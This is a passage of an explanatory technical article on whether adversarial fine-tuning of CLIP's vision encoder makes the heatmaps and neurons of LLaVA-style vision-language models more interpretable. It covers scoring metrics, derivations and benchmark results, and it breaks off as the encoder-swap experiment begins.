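# Does making a vision encoder more interpretable make the vision-language models built on it more interpretable?

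## What counts as interpretability in an encoder and in a larger model?

A large vision-language model (LVLM) is a language model that answers questions about images. A network called the vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), and a small network called the projector maps those vectors into the space where the language model represents words. The language model receives the image only in this form. Developers often use a ready-made encoder, and a common choice is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions to give matching pairs similar vectors. The open model LLaVA combines a CLIP encoder with the language model Vicuna.

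A network is interpretable to the extent that people can understand explanations of what it does. One way to make a vision encoder more interpretable is adversarial fine-tuning, further training that keeps the encoder's output stable under worst-case small changes to the image. Heat maps of which parts of the image affected the output become cleaner, and the encoder's neurons correspond more closely to things people can name. A vision-language model passes the encoder's output through a projector to a language model, and this larger model may not be more interpretable even if the encoder is.

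The answer matters because many systems reuse the same few encoders. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (Madasu, Lal and colleagues, 2024) lists video retrieval, image generation and segmentation among the uses of CLIP. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) notes that the LLaVA design has spread to biomedical assistants and to models that describe single regions of an image. If a gain in an encoder's interpretability carried over, every system built on that encoder would benefit from the same work. Otherwise, each system would need its own interpretability work.

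### From the pixels to an answer

Suppose someone gives LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a dog on a beach and asks what animal it shows. The encoder, a version of CLIP that takes 336-by-336-pixel images, divides the picture into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels.

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) describes how the encoder, a vision transformer, works. Each image patch becomes a vector called a patch token, and the network adds one more vector, the class token, that belongs to no patch. All 577 tokens then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads add content from the other tokens to each token, in proportions (the attention weights) that sum to one. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and people usually call the individual units in this network the encoder's neurons.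 After the last layer, CLIP projects only the class token into a space shared with text and measures its cosine similarity to the vector of a sentence such as "A photo of a dog".

CLIP uses the class token to represent the whole image, but LLaVA-1.5 discards it. The default settings in Hugging Face's *LLaVa* documentation, which closely match the released 7-billion-parameter model, select the encoder's second-to-last layer and reserve 576 positions for the image, one per patch. Two independent code bases also exclude the class token. EasyDeL drops the first token from the selected layer's output, and vLLM subtracts one from the encoder's token count. The encoder has 24 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), so the language model receives the 576 patch tokens from layer 23, and layer 24 does not affect the answer.

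This choice goes back to the first LLaVA model. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested both options on multiple-choice science questions and got 90.92% accuracy with features from before the last layer and 89.96% with features from after it. They guessed that the last layer focuses on global, abstract properties of the image, while the layer before it keeps more local detail. The gap is small and comes from one benchmark, so it doesn't confirm their explanation.

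The projector then turns the encoder's features $Z_v$ into visual tokens $H_v$. In the first LLaVA it was a single matrix $W$, so $H_v = W \cdot Z_v$. LLaVA-1.5 uses two layers with a nonlinearity in between. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gives the dimensions as 1,024 inputs per patch token, 4,096 hidden units and 4,096 outputs, which is the length of a word vector in the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. The projector has about 21 million weights, a tiny part of the whole model. It processes each patch token separately, so every visual token keeps its place on the 24-by-24 grid, which is necessary for drawing a heat map from the language model's side.

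The language model then processes visual tokens and word tokens as one sequence through 32 layers, and the word tokens pick up image content by attention. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) located this transfer by blocking it in a few neighbouring layers at a time. In LLaVA, performance dropped most when the transfer was blocked around layer 8, and did not drop when it was blocked in the first or last layers. After the final layer, the model computes a probability for each possible next token and outputs "dog".

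Liu and colleagues kept the encoder's weights fixed throughout the training of the first LLaVA. They first trained the projector alone, then the projector and the language model together. The encoder therefore still has any properties it had beforehand, but how the projector and the language model use those properties is a separate question.

### Heat maps and their scores

A saliency map is a heat map over the image that is meant to show which pixels or patches mattered to an output. There are many methods for making one, and three are especially common.

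A simple gradient heatmap shows how sensitive one output number $s$ is to each pixel. For CLIP, $s$ is usually the similarity between the image and a sentence. The value at pixel $i$ is $|\partial s/\partial x_i|$, which measures how fast $s$ would change if that pixel changed a little. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network instead. It weights each channel in that layer by the average gradient of $s$ with respect to the channel, adds up the weighted channels at every position, sets negative values to zero, and enlarges the coarse result to cover the image. Attention maps show the attention weights themselves, such as those from CLIP's class token to the patches, without using derivatives.

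In an LVLM, the natural attention map shows how much a word in the answer attends to each of the 576 visual tokens. But the encoder mixes information between patches, so a patch token's position on the grid only roughly indicates where its content came from. *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) combines the language model's attention weights with the encoder's own into one map for each generated token. Such a map explains the next word of an answer, which LLaVA computes from patch tokens, whereas a gradient map of CLIP explains a similarity score, which CLIP computes from the class token.

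Researchers score a map by comparing it with a mask, a hand-drawn outline of the object. For example, suppose a toy image has four squares, with the dog in squares 1 and 2 and the beach in squares 3 and 4. The map gives squares 1 to 4 heat values of 0.50, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.05.

| Measure | Definition | Toy image |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 1 if the hottest point lies on the object, otherwise 0; a dataset's score is the average | Square 1 is hottest: 1 |
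| Energy pointing game | Heat on the object divided by total heat | 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65 |
| Average precision | Go from the hottest square to the coolest; at each object square, take the share of squares so far that show the object; average these shares | (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 ≈ 0.83 |
| Mask-IoU (intersection over union) | Turn the map into a mask with a cutoff; divide its overlap with the object by the area the two cover together | Cutoff 0.25 keeps squares 1 and 3: 1/3 |
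| Gini index | Unevenness of the heat, from 0 (equal everywhere) towards 1 (all in one place) | 0.375 |

The Gini index needs a formula. With the $N$ heat values in rising order $c_1 \le \dots \le c_N$,

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_k}{\sum_j c_j}\cdot\frac{N-k+\tfrac12}{N}.$$

For the toy image, the sum is 0.3125, so the index is 0.375. The index measures sparsity and ignores the mask, so a map with all its heat on one square gets 0.75 whether that square shows the dog or the sea. Mask-IoU has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff to 0.1 raises the toy image's score from 1/3 to 2/3.

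All of these scores also depend on the method used to make the map. On unmodified CLIP, Gong and colleagues found that the hottest point landed on the right object for 25.77% of images with simple gradients, 51.00% with Grad-CAM and 86.61% with Grad-ECLIP, a more elaborate method designed for CLIP. They relied mostly on the two simpler methods, since a good map from an elaborate one may owe more to the method than to the network. That seems fair for studying the network, but someone who just wants a usable map of CLIP could have had a decent one from Grad-ECLIP without changing the encoder.

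Mask-based scores have a more fundamental limitation, because a mask marks where people think the evidence should be. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map highlights the water, which counts as a miss in the pointing game.

### Neurons, heads and sparse features

Researchers use the other family of measures to try to name the units inside the network. A neuron is concept-aligned if its activation across many images tracks one concept that people can name.

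Network Dissection finds such neurons with a dataset in which people have labelled the pixels of each image by object, part, texture, material, colour and so on. It runs every image through the network and records where the neuron's activation exceeds a high threshold. These areas are the neuron's regions. For each concept, it then computes the overlap between the neuron's regions and the concept's labelled regions, again as intersection over union. If the neuron's regions cover 800 pixels in total, the "cat" regions cover 1,000, and 600 pixels belong to both, the score is 600/1,200, or 0.5. The method names the neuron after its highest-scoring concept and counts it as a detector if that score is high enough.

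CLIP-Dissect needs no pixel labels. In the version that Gong and colleagues used, it goes like this:

1. Take a set of probing images and a list of concepts, here the 20,000 most common English words.
2. For each concept $c$, let a pre-trained CLIP model compute the similarity of the word to every probing image. This gives a long list of numbers, $S_c$.
3. For each neuron $k$, record its activation on every probing image. This gives a list of the same length, $A_k$.
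4. Compare $A_k$ with every $S_c$. The concept with the closest match becomes the neuron's name, and the closeness of the match is its alignment score.

A neuron with activations of 9 and 8 on two pictures of cats, 1 on a car and 0 on a beach would match "cat" if CLIP gives that word high similarity to the cat pictures and low similarity to the others. The method takes little compute and covers a large vocabulary. But because CLIP supplies the labels, it may share mistakes with the network under study when that network is also a CLIP model.

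It matters where in the encoder these measurements are taken. Gong and colleagues computed their CLIP-Dissect scores on the class token of the last layer. LLaVA-1.5 uses neither that token nor that layer, so the scores describe activations that never reach its language model. They ran Network Dissection on the penultimate layer, which is closer to what LLaVA receives.

Attention heads can also be labelled by the concepts they represent. Madasu and colleagues took the heads in the last four layers of six CLIP models, found the text descriptions that best fit each head's output, and had ChatGPT label what the descriptions had in common ("colours", "animals"). Their entanglement score is how often heads share a label, on average, so lower is better. Their association score is the share of heads with at least three descriptions that fit the label, which they checked by hand. A large OpenCLIP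 model scored 0.343 on entanglement and 0.562 on association, while a smaller one scored 0.541 and 0.166.

Many neurons can't be named after a single concept. Gandelsman and colleagues found that CLIP's neurons each correspond to several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate these concepts. An SAE is a small added network that converts a vector of activations $h$ from some layer into a much longer vector $f$, then reconstructs $h$ from $f$. Training pushes nearly all the entries of $f$ to zero. The standard training loss is $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$, where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ controls how strongly active entries are penalized. For a patch token of 1,024 numbers, $f$ might have 8,192 entries, called features, with a few dozen active at once. Ideally, "ship" and "car" each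 get their own feature. People name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. They test its effect by steering, which means raising or lowering its activation, feeding the altered reconstruction back into the network and observing the output. An SAE makes the encoder more readable without changing its weights. Its reconstruction is imperfect, however, so the features don't explain everything in the original activations.

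Inside the LVLM, the obvious units to describe are the visual tokens. Here too, the share that counts as interpretable depends heavily on the method. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to judge whether descriptions of visual tokens fitted the image, across 15 models. 32% of the tokens counted as interpretable when the descriptions came from the nearest words in the language model's input vocabulary, and 24% did with the output vocabulary. The figure was 68% with the paper's own method, which compares a visual token to words in the context of whole sentences.

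### Three meanings of "transfer"

Suppose a developer replaces LLaVA's encoder with a more interpretable one and leaves all the other weights unchanged (an encoder swap). The claim that interpretability has transferred could then mean any of three things.

Saying that an LVLM has become more interpretable could mean any of three things. The map claim is that its heatmaps are sharper, with more of the heat for the words of its answers falling on the relevant object. The unit claim is that its visual units, such as the visual tokens or the features an SAE finds in them, are easier to name. The faithfulness claim is that the maps and names better reflect what caused the answers. Testing faithfulness requires an intervention, which means changing what the explanation singles out and checking whether the answer changes.

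Medical and safety uses depend on the faithfulness claim, which neither of the other claims implies. In CLIP, a neuron can have an accurate name and still make no visible difference when it is removed. Gandelsman and colleagues report that a single neuron's direct effect on CLIP's output is negligible, and that removing one neuron reveals little because others encode the same concept. The rest of the network can also partly compensate for the loss of a whole layer's neurons. When they replaced the activations of all the neurons in one layer with averages, CLIP still classified 52.3% of images correctly. When they removed only the contribution that flows through the later attention heads to the output, so that the rest of the network could not compensate, accuracy was 29.6%.

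Suppose we show an LVLM 100 photographs of tennis players and ask what each player is holding. It answers "a racket" every time. With the original encoder, 20% of the heat in the map for the word "racket" lies on the racket. After the swap, 70% does, so the map claim holds. But if we paint over the racket in every photograph, the model still answers "a racket" in 95 cases with either encoder. If we paint over the court and the net instead, the answer changes in 80 cases. The faithfulness claim therefore fails, because the answer depended mainly on the court and the net.

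This is plausible because, after 23 layers of attention, the patch token at the racket's position can hold plenty of information about the court, and the language model may attend to that position for that reason. The sharper map would then do some harm. A user who saw the heat concentrated on the player's hand would have more confidence in the answer, even if the player were holding a water bottle and the answer were wrong.

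## How does adversarial fine-tuning make an encoder more interpretable?

Adversarial fine-tuning began as a defence against adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. CLIP is extremely vulnerable to these. Gong and colleagues tested a large CLIP encoder on 13 zero-shot benchmarks, where the model classifies images by comparing them with sentences, without training on the benchmark. Its average accuracy was 72.95% on unaltered images and 0.00% when an attack could shift each colour value by up to 2/255 of the full range.

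The standard defence is adversarial training. For each training image, an algorithm searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, and the network then trains on the altered image. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) cites several papers from 2019 and 2020 that noticed a side effect. The gradient maps of adversarially trained networks were sparser and followed the shapes and contours of objects more closely, although nobody had trained the networks for that. The link also seems to work in reverse, since in 2018 Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised large gradients directly and got networks that were more robust and easier to interpret.

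### Why robust networks have sparse gradients

If a score depends linearly on two pixels, $s = g_1x_1 + g_2x_2$, and each pixel can change by at most $\varepsilon$, then the score can change by at most $\varepsilon(|g_1| + |g_2|)$, which is $\varepsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient. The gradients (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) have the same Euclidean length, but with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ an attack can move the score by 0.14 for the first and only 0.10 for the second. So a network that has to withstand such attacks does better if it concentrates its gradient on few pixels, and its gradient map then has few bright pixels.

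Real networks aren't linear. Lunk and colleagues proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. As the training set and the layer grow and the attacks shrink, training selects, among the classifiers with the lowest possible loss, one that minimises

$$\int \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f],$$

where the integral is the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient over the data and $[f]$ measures how complex the classifier is. The proof covers a close variant of adversarial training and not the original procedure, and one hidden layer is a long way from CLIP's encoder.

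In their experiments, they measured gradients in ResNet18 networks trained on small images and in ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Stronger adversarial training gave smaller and sparser gradients in both. Even attacks too weak to reduce accuracy much had a visible effect. As a control, they limited the total (Euclidean) size of the change instead of the change per pixel, and sparsity did not increase. We would expect this from the two-pixel example, because an attack with a Euclidean limit moves both scores equally far. The result also suggests that sparse maps come from the type of limit on the attack and not from robustness in general.

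### The training loss

Gong and colleagues start with two copies of CLIP's image encoder. One copy stays fixed and supplies a target $I_x$, its embedding (final vector) of the unaltered image $x$. The other copy, $f_\theta$, has weights $\theta$ that training adjusts to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \max_\delta \; \tfrac12 \big\lVert \mathbb{E}_z f_\theta(x + z + \delta) - I_x \big\rVert^2 - h(\delta).$$

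Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, $h(\delta)$ is a cost that grows with the size of the change, and $z$ is Gaussian noise. A training step goes like this:

1. The fixed copy computes $I_x$.
2. An algorithm alters the pixels in ten steps of 1/255 each. Every step moves the embedding further from $I_x$, less the cost $h$, and uses a fresh sample of noise.
3. The weights of the other copy change slightly, so that its embedding of the altered image moves back towards $I_x$.

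The two copies start out identical, so without the noise, the distance between their embeddings of the unaltered image would start at zero, and training could stall at the original weights.

The main experiments used ViT-B/16, which divides images into 16-by-16-pixel patches and is smaller than LLaVA's encoder. Two passes over ImageNet's training images took 34 hours on two RTX 4090 graphics cards.

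Nothing in this loss mentions heatmaps. The connection comes from the choice of $h$:

$$h(\delta) = \begin{cases} \frac{\eta}{2\varepsilon}\lVert \delta \rVert^2 & \text{if every } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon, \\ \infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

No colour value can change by more than $\varepsilon$ (4/255 in the main experiments), and within that limit larger changes incur a larger penalty. The constant $\eta$ was 1/255.

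It is easiest to see what $h$ does in a version of the loss that includes a caption. Let $s(x)$ be the similarity between the caption's vector and the noise-averaged embedding of the image, and let $s_0$ be the similarity that the original encoder gave. Training should keep $s(x+\delta)$ close to $s_0$, so the loss contains $\frac12(s(x+\delta) - s_0)^2$. For small changes, $s(x+\delta) \approx s(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla s(x)$. Substituting this and keeping only the terms up to first order in $\delta$ gives

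$$\tfrac12\omega^2 + \max_\delta \big[\,\omega\,\delta\cdot\nabla s(x) - h(\delta)\,\big], \qquad \omega = |s(x) - s_0|.$$

The maximum is a standard object in optimisation, the Fenchel conjugate of $h$. Its definition is $h^\star(u) = \max_\delta\,[u\cdot\delta - h(\delta)]$, and here $u = \omega\nabla s(x)$. Training therefore minimises a function of the gradient. For the $h$ above, the maximum can be worked out separately for each component:

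$$h^\star(u) = \varepsilon\sum_i H_\eta(u_i), \qquad H_\eta(u_i) = \begin{cases} u_i^2/(2\eta) & \text{if } |u_i| \le \eta, \\ |u_i| - \eta/2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$H_\eta$ is the Huber function, an absolute value with its corner at zero rounded off. Suppose $\eta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, which have the same ratio as in the experiments, and consider one small and one large gradient component.

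| Component $u$ | Worst change $\delta$ | Penalty $u\delta - \frac{\eta}{2\varepsilon}\delta^2$ | Slope of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.010 − 0.005 = 0.005 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 (at the limit) | 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38 | 0.4 |

The slope shows how hard training pushes a component towards zero. The large component is 20 times the size of the small one, but the push on it is only twice as strong. With a squared penalty, the push would be 20 times as strong, so training would mostly shrink the few large components and leave many small ones, which look like speckle on a map. The Huber penalty pushes moderate components almost as hard as large ones, so the moderate ones remain only if the encoder can't reproduce its target without them. The push fades far below $\eta$, so components become very small but not exactly zero.

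This is a good reason to expect sparser gradients, but not a proof. The penalty applies to $\omega\nabla s$, so to first order it vanishes wherever the new encoder already matches the old similarity. Gong and colleagues also prove that the relative error from the linear approximation is at most $5/(2\mu\sigma^2)$, where $\mu$ measures the curvature of $h$ and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. With their settings, $\mu = \eta/\varepsilon = 1/4$ and $\sigma = 1/255$, so the bound is about 650,000, which is too large to guarantee that the approximation is accurate.

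Changing the penalty provided better support for the theory. Penalising neighbouring pixels as groups made CLIP's gradient maps more compact and connected, while adding a squared term to the Huber penalty gave maps much like the original ones. These are visual comparisons of a few images, but the maps changed as the theory predicts.

### Training without captions

The first loss above contains no caption, and the derivation needed one. An inequality connects them. A caption's vector $T$ has length one, so for any two image embeddings $a$ and $b$,

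$$|T\cdot a - T\cdot b| \le \lVert a - b\rVert.$$

If an attack can't move an image's embedding far, it can't change the image's similarity to any caption by much. Minimising the distance between embeddings therefore limits the change for all captions, so the method works on collections of images without text, such as many medical datasets. The new encoder also stays compatible with CLIP's original text encoder. However, the loss directly constrains only the final image embedding, which comes from the class token, and not the layer-23 patch tokens that LLaVA-1.5 takes as input.

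Covering all captions also helps because an attack against one sentence can fail against other descriptions of the same image. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked images from six animal classes by lowering their similarity to sentences of the form "A photo of a {label}". Every attack succeeded by that measure, but only 64.8% also lowered the similarity to richer descriptions written by a language model, and only 28.6% succeeded when the measure compared such descriptions with separate regions of the image. An encoder trained against one template may therefore learn to resist only attacks on that template.

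Gong and colleagues compared the caption-free loss with the version that uses captions on a larger encoder, ViT-L/14, using the captioned photographs of the COCO dataset. The hottest point of a simple gradient map fell on the right object in 49.10% of images when the encoder was trained with captions, and in 28.88% when it was trained without them. With Grad-CAM, the caption-free version did slightly better, at 60.41% against 58.02%. Its zero-shot accuracy was also higher, averaging 57.54% against 48.89%. The caption-free version looks like the better choice for someone who wants to reuse the encoder elsewhere, though it gives up much of the improvement in simple gradients.

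### What happened to the heatmaps

The main test used 12,419 photographs from 919 ImageNet categories, and each photograph had a mask of the object. Gong and colleagues used ViT-B/16, before and after fine-tuning, to make maps for the correct category name. The results are percentages.

| Map | Pointing game | Energy pointing game | Average precision | Mask-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradients | 25.77 → 71.15 | 31.32 → 53.98 | 34.45 → 59.85 | 2.16 → 4.31 |
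| Grad-CAM | 51.00 → 73.98 | 43.71 → 63.76 | 49.18 → 62.34 | 16.19 → 19.39 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 86.61 → 87.40 | 60.54 → 62.77 | 76.82 → 78.34 | 25.70 → 27.97 |

Adversarial fine-tuning greatly improved the two simple methods but barely improved Grad-ECLIP. Even after fine-tuning, both simple methods found the object less often than Grad-ECLIP did on unmodified CLIP. The original encoder therefore already contained information about the object's location, and fine-tuning mostly made it detectable with the simpler methods. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), for example, used maps of chest X-rays to show a difference between two encoders, neither of them adversarially trained. A CLIP model fine-tuned on X-rays matched the phrase about opacities to the actual anomaly, whereas the original CLIP responded mainly to the word "lobe". The improvement in simpler methods matters most for a system that has no equivalent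 of Grad-ECLIP.

The size of the encoder seems to matter too. In another comparison on the same masks, Gong and colleagues report only 33.19% for simple gradients after their fine-tuning, compared with 71.15% in the table. They don't explain the gap, but the most likely reason is that they used the larger ViT-L/14 encoder there, as they did in their other comparisons with the same competing method. Their caption-free result on that encoder was similarly low. They also say that gradient maps get harder to read as networks grow. LLaVA uses an encoder of this larger type, so the 71.15% figure is probably too optimistic for it.

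*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced the rival method, FARE, to improve robustness, not interpretability. FARE limits the change to each pixel but has no quadratic penalty. It scored 30.06% with simple gradients and 70.05% with Grad-CAM, against 33.19% and 74.31% for the new method. These gaps are small, so most of the benefit probably comes from almost any kind of adversarial training with a per-pixel limit, with the carefully chosen $h$ adding a little.

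Gong and colleagues also used a test called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). They deleted the top few percent of pixels ranked by each map, trained networks on the altered images, and measured accuracy. If a map marks pixels that carry information about the category, accuracy should fall quickly as more of them are deleted. Accuracy fell faster with maps from the fine-tuned encoder, for both simple gradients and Grad-CAM, on Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet) and on two datasets outside ImageNet, one of birds and one of general objects.

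ROAR can't test faithfulness here, although it is sometimes treated as such a test. The networks that lose accuracy after the deletions are newly trained, so the result shows that the marked pixels are useful for recognising the object, but not that CLIP used them.

Fine-tuning also made the maps far more stable. Gong and colleagues added faint random noise to images and measured how similar the Grad-CAM maps stayed, with 100% meaning identical. With noise of 1/255, the score was 91.18% for the original encoder and 99.99% for the fine-tuned one. At 9/255, the scores were 70.58% and 98.55%. This is expected because the loss trains the encoder to give the same output when noise is present.

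In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that adversarially trained networks have sparser saliency maps that vary less with the input, but that these maps can still change noticeably when a perturbation leaves the prediction the same. They added a small block that smooths the network's internal feature maps, which made the saliency maps more stable while preserving most of their sparsity. People also rated the resulting saliency maps higher.

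There is evidence that attacks and heatmaps are connected in CLIP itself. In *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) made heatmaps by comparing an image's local features with the category name, before and after an attack. In several pictures of animals, the attack moved the heat from the head to the background or another object. They then trained CLIP to keep the attacked image's map close to the original, and reported a 9.58% gain in accuracy under attack over the best earlier method. They trained on the category labels at the same time, so some of the robustness may come from the labels. Still, the result fits Ross and Doshi-Velez's earlier finding that work on a model's explanations can improve its defence against attacks.

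Feature inversion is another way to test robust CLIP encoders, and it doesn't use masks. It starts from an arbitrary image and follows the gradient until the image's embedding matches a chosen target. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) shows that with a robust encoder, different random starts lead to images with the same recognisable content, sometimes mirrored. The same procedure can turn a sentence into a picture of what the encoder associates with it. If following the gradient produces recognisable objects, the gradient must contain more than outlines. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that CLIP's text encoder also became easier to invert after adversarial fine-tuning. These results still concern CLIP's own embeddings, and an inverted image shows what would produce an embedding, which is not necessarily what produced it in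 a given photograph.

### What happened to the neurons

There is less evidence on neurons. Gong and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50, a ViT-B and a ViT-L, and plotted how well each neuron matched its best word. A network trained on ImageNet labels scored lowest, ordinary CLIP scored higher, and adversarially fine-tuned CLIP scored highest. The gain from fine-tuning was larger for larger encoders, the reverse of what seems to happen with simple gradient maps. Stronger attacks during fine-tuning improved the match up to $\varepsilon = 4/255$ but not beyond. A small amount of training produced most of the gain.

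The paper's opening figure also shows 42 concept detectors in the original encoder and 159 after fine-tuning, but its caption doesn't explain how they were counted. The main text defines a neuron as a detector of whichever concept matches it best, and by that rule every neuron detects something. The count must therefore depend on a cutoff, but neither the cutoff nor the layer appears with the numbers. If many neurons had scored just below the cutoff, a modest rise in all the scores could have produced the near-fourfold increase. For the second-to-last layer, Gong and colleagues show the activations of a single neuron that detects cats, and these follow the animals more closely after fine-tuning.

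The gradient argument doesn't directly explain any of this, because a score can depend on few pixels while each neuron inside the network still responds to several unrelated things. One possible explanation involves superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. The features then overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. These unintended activations stay small in ordinary images, but an attack can trigger many at once until they add up to an error.

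Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested how superposition relates to adversarial robustness in toy networks that squeeze 100 features through 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. More superposition made the networks easier to attack. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per unit and roughly halved the overlap between features. Researchers can't count features directly in ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' activations. With the same number of active features allowed, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately than those of ordinary networks. This is consistent with less superposition in the robust networks, but the evidence is indirect.

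Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested which features robust networks lose, using data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarially trained toy networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels. With fewer features to represent, a network can overlap them less. But the data made this outcome likely. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, and the attack can change an input by a tenth of the average input's length, which is about 1 or more. An attack could therefore overwrite any weak feature completely, so representing it would have helped the network little. Features in photographs are not so clearly divided into strong and weak.

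In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results. They used a sparse autoencoder to estimate each feature's share $p_i$ of a layer's total activation, then computed the effective number of features, $F = e^{H(p)}$, where $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ is the entropy of the shares. Four equally active features give $F = 4$, and if one of them dominates, $F$ falls towards 1. Across several kinds of network and three datasets of small images, adversarially trained networks became more robust and used more features when the task was simple and they had plenty of capacity, but used fewer features when the task was hard or the network was small. If this pattern extends to CLIP, whose task is very broad, adversarial fine-tuning should lower $F$ and so reduce superposition, but this extrapolates from much smaller networks.

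Gong and colleagues favour a different explanation, specific to CLIP. Its original training treats every caption except an image's own as wrong, even captions that fit the image. They think this makes the encoder's output change too abruptly between similar images, and that fine-tuning smooths out these changes. This can't fully explain the improvement in the maps, because they also improved in an ordinary image classifier that never trained on captions. It could still fully explain the results for the neurons.

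The maps and the neurons may well improve for separate reasons. In Lunk and colleagues' experiments, only attacks with a per-pixel limit made gradients sparser, but Gorton and Lewis used attacks with a Euclidean limit and still found signs of less superposition.

### The cost in accuracy

The fine-tuned encoder loses some of the original's abilities. Gong and colleagues measured this loss on ViT-L/14, again in percentages.

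| Encoder | ImageNet | Average of the 13 other datasets | EuroSAT | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.90 | 72.95 | 62.65 | 79.17 |
| $\varepsilon = 1/255$ | 75.92 | 70.11 | 31.61 | 75.74 |
| $\varepsilon = 2/255$ | 74.60 | 67.06 | 24.74 | 70.34 |
| $\varepsilon = 4/255$ | 70.88 | 60.99 | 18.56 | 57.64 |

At 1/255, the mildest setting, accuracy falls by an average of 2.84 points, and about 84% of the total drop comes from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images sorted by land use. Accuracy on EuroSAT falls by half, while the other 12 datasets lose only half a point on average. ImageNet accuracy rises, probably because the fine-tuning used ImageNet's own training images. EuroSAT's images look very different from ImageNet's. Its categories may depend on fine textures that the encoder learns to ignore, or ImageNet may contain too few images of that kind. Gong and colleagues suspect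 that more varied training images would reduce the loss, but they didn't test this.

Fine-tuning at 4/255 lowers accuracy broadly. Accuracy falls by more than 21 points on flowers and from 95.20% to 78.47% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. But the encoder classifies 46.30% of images correctly on average under the 2/255 attacks that reduced the original encoder's accuracy to zero.

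The large gains in the pointing game came from this stronger setting, on the smaller ViT-B/16. For the milder 1/255 setting, Gong and colleagues show gradient maps that look much cleaner than the original encoder's, but they give no localisation scores. The milder setting keeps more of the accuracy, but readers can judge its maps only from a handful of pictures.

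## What happened when the fine-tuned encoder was put into LLaVA?

In LLaVA, the encoder's output passes through a projector and a 32-layer language model before it affects an answer. Gong and colleagues also tested a much smaller change, a linear probe. They froze the encoder and trained one layer of weights on top of it, so the score of category $k$ is $s_k = w_k \cdot f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the image's embedding. The weights $w_k$ come from labelled images instead of a sentence. They compared heatmaps of these scores with the ImageNet object masks, again in percentages.

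| Map | Pointing game | Energy pointing game | Average precision | Mask-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradients | 27.75 → 65.79 | 32.62 → 51.20 | 35.22 → 56.52 | 2.51 → 4.06 |
| Grad-CAM | 33.29 → 33.59 | 36.28 → 37.02 | 38.85 → 40.33 | 9.89 → 10.62 |

With simple gradients, most of the improvement carried over to LLaVA. The pointing game score rose by 38 points, compared with 45 when CLIP matched images to category names. With Grad-CAM, the gain shrank from 23 points in CLIP to 0.3 in LLaVA. Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that a map correctly assigns to object or background, fell from 60.55% to 59.20%.

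The training loss can explain the result for simple gradients. The inequality behind training without captions also holds for a weight vector $w$ of any norm, with $\lVert w\rVert$ as an extra factor on the right-hand side. The loss should therefore encourage sparse gradients for every score that a linear layer computes from the embedding, whatever the categories.

For Grad-CAM, a new classifier changes the channel weights, and the fine-tuning loss doesn't control where in the image each channel is active. That may be why the gain disappeared, but Gong and colleagues don't discuss it. In their remove-and-retrain tests, however, deleting the pixels that these Grad-CAM maps ranked highest lowered accuracy faster after fine-tuning. The maps may have become better at marking informative pixels without following the object more closely.

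A single new layer removed one of the two gains. This is a bad sign for LLaVA, because Grad-CAM on a vision transformer usually uses late patch tokens, which are also where LLaVA gets its image input.

### The swap and the example maps

Gong and colleagues replaced LLaVA's CLIP encoder with their fine-tuned one and kept the rest of the model. They expected the new encoder to work with the other parts because fine-tuning pulls each embedding back towards the original encoder's. They then asked LLaVA about photographs from COCO and drew heatmaps for individual words in its answers.

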